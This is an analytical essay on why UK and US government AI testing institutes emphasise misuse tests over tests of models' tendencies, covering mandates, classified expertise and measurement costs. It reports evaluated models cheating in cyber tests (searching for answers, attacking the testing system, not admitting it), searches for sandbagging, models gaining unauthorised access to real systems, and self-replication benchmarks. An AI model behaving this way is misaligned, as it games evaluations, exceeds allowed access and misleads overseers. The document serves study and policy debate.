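Self-replication poses the opposite problem for the explanation, because testers can measure it fairly easily and it is not misuse. AISI's RepliBench divides the task into four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining computing power, copying the model across, and keeping it running there. Success rates on 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests rose to 60% by 2025. Even the best models still struggled with the later stages, and AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If ease of measurement decided what gets tested, tests like these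 should be about as common as cyber tests, but AISI's blog in 2026 had two posts on autonomy capability and seven on cyber. The difficulty of measuring tendencies can explain why testers prefer to study abilities, but not why they prefer the abilities that matter for misuse.

Capability scores are better read as lower bounds, because a model may do more with better software, further training or more computing power. AISI often cannot retrain the models it tests and does not always give them as much computing power as it could. Two weeks of work on the software around one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the processing the original needed. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's limited time or money.

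Cheating can push scores the other way. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat without being prompted to. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule to get the answer, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

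AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and it knows of no successful cheating that has inflated them. But this checking takes time, and AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the models can't replace the checking, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

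The cheating rates also measure a propensity, although AISI got them from tests designed to measure hacking ability. AISI has also reused old material to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. An automated monitor checked more than 2,700 transcripts and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. If the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 900. The monitor may well have missed some cases, but gathering this kind of evidence takes little extra work for an institute that already runs thousands of cyber tests.

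### Cheap stand-ins

A defender of the measurability explanation can accept much of this and reply that testers seldom try to measure real uplift and instead use easier stand-ins, such as question sets. In 2025 xAI relied on public benchmarks for misuse, including virology questions, multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, laboratory protocols with a deliberate mistake to find, and 40 hacking challenges. AISI built private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry, with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift in past models, then using it to forecast uplift from new ones. They would save human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts.

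The first premise then becomes that misuse tests easily produce results that people accept, whether or not those results are valid measures of real harm. This claim is more plausible. Low scores on a simple proxy for an ability are also informative, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to guide a novice through a virology project, unless it is withholding answers it could give. A clean result on a propensity test is less reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test.

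In biology, this kind of reassurance did not last long. Models overtook PhD-level experts on AISI's open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best scores were up to 60% above the experts'. The laboratory trial made clear that a high score does not show that a novice would succeed at the bench, so the questions can no longer show whether a novice would succeed or fail. Cyber tests still separate stronger models from weaker ones and can be scored automatically. That may be why AISI's published work on cyber has grown so much faster than its work on biology, although secrecy could produce the same pattern.

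Tendencies also have easy-to-run proxy tests, such as MASK and PropensityBench. Question sets for social bias are older than either, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that much of the existing work on propensities has been about bias or other harmful outputs. Yet the UK government removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, so being easy to measure was not enough to keep the subject in AISI's testing.

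The cost of a test can be a result of priorities as well as a cause of them. Biology question sets became cheap to run only after somebody had paid experts to write the questions, set a human baseline and try out protocols in a laboratory. Propensity testing has begun to benefit from similar investment. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software for simulating situations in which a model might misbehave. AISI built its sabotage scenarios on Petri and published its first propensity test the following month.

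That timing fits the measurability explanation well, at least for AISI. But AISI had already put propensity on its research agenda in May 2025, before Petri was public, and it then did its own work to make the simulations realistic. CAISI could have downloaded the same software but has published no comparable test. Part of the difference in cost between misuse tests and propensity tests therefore probably reflects earlier decisions about which subjects to fund.

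## Mandate: what government institutes are told to test

Ministers and officials make many of the decisions about which subjects a government institute funds. AISI is a directorate of a British government department and CAISI is part of an American one, so neither can simply test whatever interests its scientists. According to the mandate explanation, they test what their governments assign to them, and both governments assigned national security. Officials mostly understand national security as protection from hostile people, such as enemy agents, terrorists and criminals. The institutes therefore mostly run misuse tests, which are needed to find out what those people could do with a model.

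The weak point is the assumption that threats come from hostile people. A model that broke into a hospital's computers without being told to would also threaten the country. If ministers see it that way, a security mandate is a reason to test propensity. Both governments have put what they want from their institutes in writing more than once, so it is possible to check.

### What ministers asked of AISI

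In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advanced AI safety for the public benefit, and mentioned national security only in passing. It had started from three risk areas in a government discussion paper (misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems), then set its priorities after talking to industry and academia. It chose areas where the risks were "both significant and plausible" and where it had the expertise in-house or could find a partner with that expertise.

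On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks it would study, all of which involve people misusing AI. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

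Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) gave the same examples, but also cited the International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and added that the country must not ignore these risks. Kyle, who had put "security" into the institute's name, therefore also counted loss of control as a security matter, though he treated it as a future risk.

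AISI explained its choice of subjects in its May 2025 research agenda. It gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to risks that the most advanced models make much worse. It also favoured work on solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver. AISI meant its six risk domains to be the most critical of the risks that "governments have a role in addressing".

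Neither document lists ease of measurement among its reasons. This is only weak evidence against the measurability explanation, because an institute is unlikely to announce that it tests whatever is easiest. Measurability could also have influenced choices made under the 2024 conditions, since a risk looks more plausible once somebody has measured it, and experts are easier to find in a subject with established tests. However, the 2025 agenda acknowledged that propensity tests would need new techniques for catching rare behaviour, and still committed AISI to building them. AISI had no need to make that commitment if it was avoiding difficult measurements.

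AISI's stated reasons do not favour misuse over loss of control either. A model that escaped its operators' control could do severe harm, would have to be advanced, and would be a problem for governments. Any lean towards misuse in AISI's mandate comes from the examples ministers chose.

### From "system autonomy" to "demonstrable risks"

The American instructions changed more. In October 2024, under President Biden, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* warned that harmful outcomes could occur "even without malicious intent". Divyansh Kaushik, an analyst at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told FedScoop that the memorandum took a "very, very broad view of national security".

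The White House (2024) told CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Where appropriate, they were also to address privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression. The White House assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

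The memorandum also required the institute, as its first task, to test at least two models within 180 days. The institute had to find out whether the models could help with cyber-attacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the building of other models with such capabilities. The last two are about loss of control at least as much as misuse. But all four are abilities, and the task did not require the institute to test what a model was inclined to do. The White House also ordered guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities, naming only biological, chemical and cyber risks.

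The Trump administration replaced these instructions in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements and the unclassified tests, but told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those are three of the four risks on the October list. The statement omitted the fourth, system autonomy, along with bias and the other civil-rights subjects. It also gave CAISI tasks that had little to do with misuse or loss of control, including assessing the state of international AI competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

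The centre's next change of name had no such effect. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the order defines the new term as the technologies the law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but in late November NIST still listed its functions in almost the same words as in June 2025, including "demonstrable risks".

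### What counts as demonstrable

The Department of Commerce did not define "demonstrable". It may have meant dangers that are already real rather than speculative, which would be a judgement about security. Or it may have meant dangers that a test can demonstrate. In that case, the mandate and measurability explanations would largely overlap, because the US government would have ordered its testing centre to test what it could measure.

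The examples do not fit the second reading well. The list includes biosecurity, although in June 2025 nobody had shown that a model could make a novice significantly more successful at laboratory work, and the 153-person trial later found no such effect. The list omits system autonomy, although AISI had released a test of self-replication skills in April 2025. It also omits bias, which researchers have been demonstrating in AI systems for years.

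Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons are established branches of security policy, concerned largely with hostile people. Lutnick complained in the same statement that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", which suggests that the aim was to narrow what counted as a security risk. "Demonstrable" therefore looks more like a security criterion than a measurability criterion. But that is a lot to infer from one adjective, and "such as" leaves the list open.

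The open wording matters more now than in 2025 because loss of control has become easier to demonstrate. Besides the OpenAI and AISI incidents of July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to The Indian Express. CAISI could study such behaviour without new instructions under either reading of "demonstrable".

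The White House has taken up the subject with companies instead. In late September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary accord there that includes commitments to monitor the alignment of frontier models as well as their capabilities, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that independent auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies agreed to stop their tools from hacking "in unintended ways". The US government therefore treats misbehaving models as a problem, but it has asked the companies and their auditors to check for it.

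CAISI's published remit may also not reflect its current orders, because officials close to the president can change what the centre works on without updating the remit. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, one of them the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to those two officials.

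### Did testing follow the instructions?

CAISI's published work after June 2025 closely follows its remit, which includes assessing adversary countries' AI systems. All five published assessments were of Chinese models. A testing body would work out how many months a Chinese model lags behind American ones in mathematics and software engineering because it was told to assess international competition, not because the lag is easy to measure or the danger is great. The match is weaker evidence of the remit's influence than it appears, because results on Chinese models are also the easiest for CAISI to publish.

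In Britain, the removal of bias from the institute's remit is the best evidence for the mandate explanation. The institute had already built a test for bias by February 2024. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, gave them to a language model acting as a friend, and asked for career advice. They then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and compared the answers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the advice was to become a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

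This was a test of a tendency, and it avoided most of the difficulties that make sabotage hard to study. The behaviour was common, so the researchers did not need hundreds of thousands of runs, and a model has no obvious reason to disguise its answers about careers. If AISI chose subjects by ease of measurement, bias should have been among the last to be dropped, but the government removed it. Kyle's letter assigned it to other programmes in the same department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on bias and discrimination.

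The government removed bias from AISI's remit, which shows that a government can stop its institute from working on a subject. But ministers never removed loss of control, so the change doesn't show that government instructions are why misuse gets more attention than loss of control.

Ministers can also add subjects, but their stated priorities are a poor guide to how much AISI publishes on each one. Kyle created the criminal misuse team in February 2025, and by May AISI was testing whether models would comply with criminal requests, such as for help with embezzlement. Yet up to late October 2026 AISI's blog had only one post reporting test results on fraud or cybercrime, compared with five on propensity, for which Kyle had created no team. Some of the criminal misuse work may be unsuitable for publication, since the team's partners include law enforcement.

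Mandates are also a poor guide to the timing of testing. AISI's official scope barely changed between May 2025 and October 2026, but in that time the institute published its first propensity test and then sharply increased its output on both propensity and cyber. Something other than the mandate must explain those changes, and better testing software and more capable models are likely candidates.

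### Loss of control under a security mandate

Critics of the renaming expected the institute to narrow its focus more than it did. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote for Fortune that AISI was no longer watching for risks to society and no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". Meyer saw the change as part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to consider bias and discrimination a priority. He feared that a range of harms it had promised to tackle would go unaddressed.

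Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected on different grounds. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence, but warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear such systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluation to be insulated from industry partnerships; the government had announced one with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name.

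The government responded that very little had changed. Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the February 2024 document, in which the institute presented its bias experiments as examples of its early work.

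The government was right about loss of control, though. Meyer's reading was fair at the time because the press release did not mention the subject, but Kyle's letter did within a fortnight. The May 2025 agenda then included autonomous systems, a team working on ways to contain models that might not share their operators' aims, and another working on alignment. AISI also planned to test models' propensity for self-preservation and for subverting controls. It continued to address risks to society as well, adding "societal resilience" as a new subject for 2025, which covered matters such as overreliance on AI and changes in the labour market. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes 20 grants that AISI awarded after the renaming for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. Birtwistle's concern about bias has held up better, since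 bias is not among the six domains in the agenda.

AISI's funding for alignment research is further evidence that a security mandate can include loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Kyle described alignment as central to the institute's work "since day one" and linked it to "safeguarding our national security" in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, even though the administration had dropped system autonomy from CAISI's list in June.

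By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's Challenge Fund, which the government presented mainly as a way to protect national security and prevent misuse, had £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI's planned budget was £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that, according to DSIT, its parent department.

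The £27 million does not show how AISI divides its own budget, because companies and philanthropies supplied part of it. It also does little to change the testing mix, because it pays for research on making models safer, most of which is not testing. Funding may not continue at this level. The government promised a second round of grants for summer 2026, but AISI later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

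Ministers went further after the incidents of summer 2026. When AISI disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action during its cyber tests, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". In October the government promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, and Narayan urged companies to investigate unexpected behaviour and hold back any system whose risks they could not control. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports both the plans and a response from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who pointed out that they contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

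The mandate explanation fails in Britain because officials there see national security as more than protection from hostile people. A weaker version still holds, because ministers list weapons and crime first when they give examples, and an institute that depends on them for funding has good reason to produce results on those topics.

### Where the priorities came from

A mandate explains what an institute does only if the institute would have done something else without it. If Kyle and Hogarth were right that the institute had always concentrated on security, the new name described a focus the institute already had. Its first agenda may also have reflected existing preferences, since the institute set its priorities after consulting industry and academia. Companies' safety frameworks also lean towards weapons and hacking, although no minister told companies what to test. Either governments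 and companies influenced each other, or both were responding to something else, such as the state of the science or a shared view of the danger.

AISI's staff also brought priorities with them. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and a team at OpenAI. At AISI he helped start a team working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. He later spent about a fifth of his technical advising time on alignment and divided the rest among most of the institute's research teams. In *Reflections on AISI*, written when he was about to leave, he argued that some of AISI's work is good because it happens inside government, and some because AISI is an independent research organisation full of talented people. He also found that the institute gained more freedom as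 it produced results. This suggests that the mandate left considerable room for staff who wanted to work on alignment.

Irving's explanation of how the work was divided gives ministers little role. For biological misuse, developers broadly agree on what an attacker might do and have already built safeguards, so AISI can try to break them. People disagree widely about how plausible loss of control is and what form it would take. When AISI began research on containing untrustworthy models, no developer had defences for this in place, so the researchers had to simulate them before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems for this purpose. On Irving's explanation, testing leans towards misuse partly because there is more to test, and it should become more balanced as companies build defences against their own models.

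CAISI seems to have had less freedom to choose what it tests. A new administration rewrote its tasks, and its published work then followed the new ones. They do not forbid propensity tests, but a centre with such a small budget has little money for subjects its government has not named.

A government also influences its institute through the partners it provides. AISI develops its cyber scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and its criminal scenarios with the Home Office and the police, and it studies dangerous science with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Each of these bodies had experts on its subject long before AISI existed. No older part of the British state had specialised in models that act against their operators, so for autonomous systems AISI borrowed risk-analysis methods from the nuclear and aviation industries and consulted AI developers and outside researchers.

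## Classified expertise: what only governments can test

These older partners also know things that outside researchers do not. Weapons designers, codebreakers and intelligence analysts work with secrets about how to build weapons, which software flaws remain unrepaired, and what hostile states can do. According to the classified expertise explanation, testers need such secrets to judge some misuse risks properly, and only governments have them. Government testers therefore specialise in those risks and leave propensity to companies, universities and nonprofits, which can study it without a security clearance.

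The argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that an organisation should concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other work. Suppose a government institute could run six weapons tests or three propensity tests in a month, while a nonprofit could run one weapons test or two propensity tests. The institute is better at both, but it gives up two weapons tests for each propensity test it runs, while the nonprofit gives up only half of one. The two would therefore get more done if the nonprofit handled propensity. An institute could take loss of control very seriously and still hardly test for it for this reason.

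A government can give a testing body a mandate without the expertise to carry it out. A minister can rewrite a mandate in an afternoon, but a team with no security clearances or weapons specialists still could not assess a bomb design. In practice, mandate and expertise are hard to separate because governments tend to give tasks to whoever already has the expertise. In May 2026, the Trump administration was debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee model testing. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, argued that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, must have the most capable hacking tools because it is "where our real computational brains are", according to Defense One (2026).

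Classified knowledge may help testers even where the science is public. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a misuse test is reassuring only if the testers are better than real attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state's experts, and they cannot easily find out how good those experts are because that information is classified. A tester with clearance at least has a better idea of whom to imitate. But Barnett and Thiergart also think misuse may be easier for anyone to evaluate than misalignment, which supports the measurability explanation just as much.

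### Nuclear weapons

The classified-expertise explanation works best for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States restricts information about their design and manufacture from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. If a company wrote a realistic exam on weapon design, its answer key could be restricted.

OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, without using classified information or restricted data. On that basis, it concluded that the model could not meaningfully assist. It added that it could not properly assess some steps in building a weapon and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy.

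Anthropic went to that department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons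 prompts and raised no false alarms, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been about weapons, whereas such conversations are rare among real users. In real use, the classifier raised false alarms on some discussions of events in the Middle East.

The NNSA's work is good evidence that some misuse testing needs government secrets. It also shows that a government can put part of what it knows into a tool that people without clearances can use, since Anthropic could run the finished classifier by itself. The example doesn't extend easily to biology and chemistry, where researchers have openly published much of the relevant science.

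### Partners with clearances

CAISI borrows expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. The founding members included the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members contribute specialists and equipment, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. NIST's open-ended list of subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities, but did not mention loss of control.

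By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements CAISI signed that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow evaluators from the taskforce to join CAISI's tests.

Microsoft already tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise". *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who said that CAISI has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. CAISI is short of computing power but has partners in the weapons laboratories, so its comparative advantage is unlikely to lie in running thousands of simulated scenarios.

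British arrangements are similar. AISI's partner in cyber testing, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. AISI's findings in turn inform its regular dealings with national security partners, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

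### A classified benchmark for hacking

In June 2026 President Trump gave classified testing a formal role in American policy with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

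The same section directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. The section gives nobody the power to require a licence, clearance or permit for a new model.

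Section 3 does not cover biology, chemistry or propensity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

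Little is public about what the agencies have done since. They briefed selected companies on the finished framework in August, but the White House decided not to publish it, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials told developers the programme would not cover open-weight models. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not say whether any company had handed over an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported.

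VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them or say why, so it is unclear whether the classified benchmark played any part. It is also hard to see how officials can reject a model under an order that rules out licensing. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had already complained to Semafor of a "de facto licensing regime".

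Cryptography is the best recent example of what the NSA can add. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies confirmed that companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies had assessed the danger with the companies but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

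The companies made these discoveries themselves and then took them to the government. The NSA's long history of codebreaking makes it well placed to judge how serious such discoveries are, and its classified knowledge was useful for interpreting the results and perhaps for deciding what to do about them. But that knowledge does not explain why the companies were studying cryptography.

### Misuse testing without secrets

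Most of the public evidence fits this explanation less well. CAISI's remit covers unclassified evaluations, and testing Chinese models on mathematics and software engineering takes skilled engineers but no weapons secrets. Its unpublished evaluations may draw more on its partners' knowledge.

Companies also test for misuse without clearances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a virology evaluation that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, contributed to. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed in partnership with CAISI to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. The fact that a private company developed a benchmark for agencies to use suggests that governments aren't the only ones who can test for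 chemical misuse.

In cyber testing, secret knowledge seems helpful but not essential. AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. Each model had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which testers can check without classified intelligence. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC may well have made the network more realistic, but a capable private firm could build something like it.

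The explanation also fits poorly with AISI's propensity tests. AISI has access to secret expertise through its partners, so if it had strictly followed its comparative advantage, it would have left sabotage to others. Instead, it published five posts on propensity. A defender could reply that AISI also looks for work that others are not doing, and took up propensity because too few others were testing it. But that would mean the division of labour had failed.

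Classified expertise explains well why governments test for nuclear risks and why the NSA takes part in cyber testing. It can't explain why companies' safety frameworks also concentrate on misuse, because the companies don't have the classified information. At most, governments may have influenced which risks the companies chose by sharing some of what they know, as the NNSA did with Anthropic.

### Whether independent evaluators fill the gap

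The argument from comparative advantage works only if somebody else tests propensity, and to some extent others do. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deception and scheming, have both tested models before release. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studies the risk of people losing control of AI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Redwood researcher Alex Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not cheating on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

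But independent evaluators test for misuse too. SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology, and Palisade Research studies what AI systems can do. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and a small share of them specialise in propensity.

They also work on terms that the companies largely set. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten, Palisade's head of policy, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Apollo saw only summaries of the model's reasoning when it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which made it harder to spot a plan to deceive.

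METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, under which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have access much like that of employees. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

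These problems weaken the case for leaving propensity testing to outsiders. Propensity testers lack time with unreleased models and enough independence to report bad news without fear of losing access, and a government may be better placed to get both. The 30 days that the NSA can have under the executive order would cover the 20 business days in the evaluators' standard, though that access is voluntary too. Comparative advantage could therefore be a reason for governments to do more propensity testing, at least while independent evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill.

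### What secrecy hides

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that CAISI's findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

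CAISI still published two assessments in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI did release the DualChem benchmark in October, but a benchmark shows only what CAISI thinks is worth measuring, not which models it has tested or what it found.

A halt like this can distort any estimate of the testing mix. Suppose a centre runs ten misuse tests and two propensity tests, and officials classify eight of the misuse tests. Outsiders then see two of each and conclude that the centre divides its effort evenly. The bias could also run the other way. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June told national-security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies that take this seriously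 have to study how models behave, and may well keep the results secret.

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. In the cryptography case, naming the affected systems would have told attackers where to look.

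Hickok objects that the order keeps too much secret. It does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and many security staff at critical infrastructure companies will not learn the results. Semafor reported that companies outside the August briefing may also decline to volunteer their models because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September for information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

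AISI's handling of Zero Energy suggests that governments can find a middle ground between publishing everything and publishing nothing. AISI released the result with many caveats, including that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC then used the finding to urge organisations to strengthen their defences, while warning that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

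Outside assessors could check secret tests without making them public. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. Universities and nonprofits run several of them, so people outside government can do classified testing with the government's permission. But Liu's assessors would check the NSA's cyber benchmark, which would still not cover propensity.

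## Legibility: what policymakers can understand and act on

Ministers, officials and legislators without technical training often decide how to respond to AI test results. According to the legibility explanation, testers concentrate on misuse because these policymakers find weapons and hacking easier to understand and act on than a model's tendencies.

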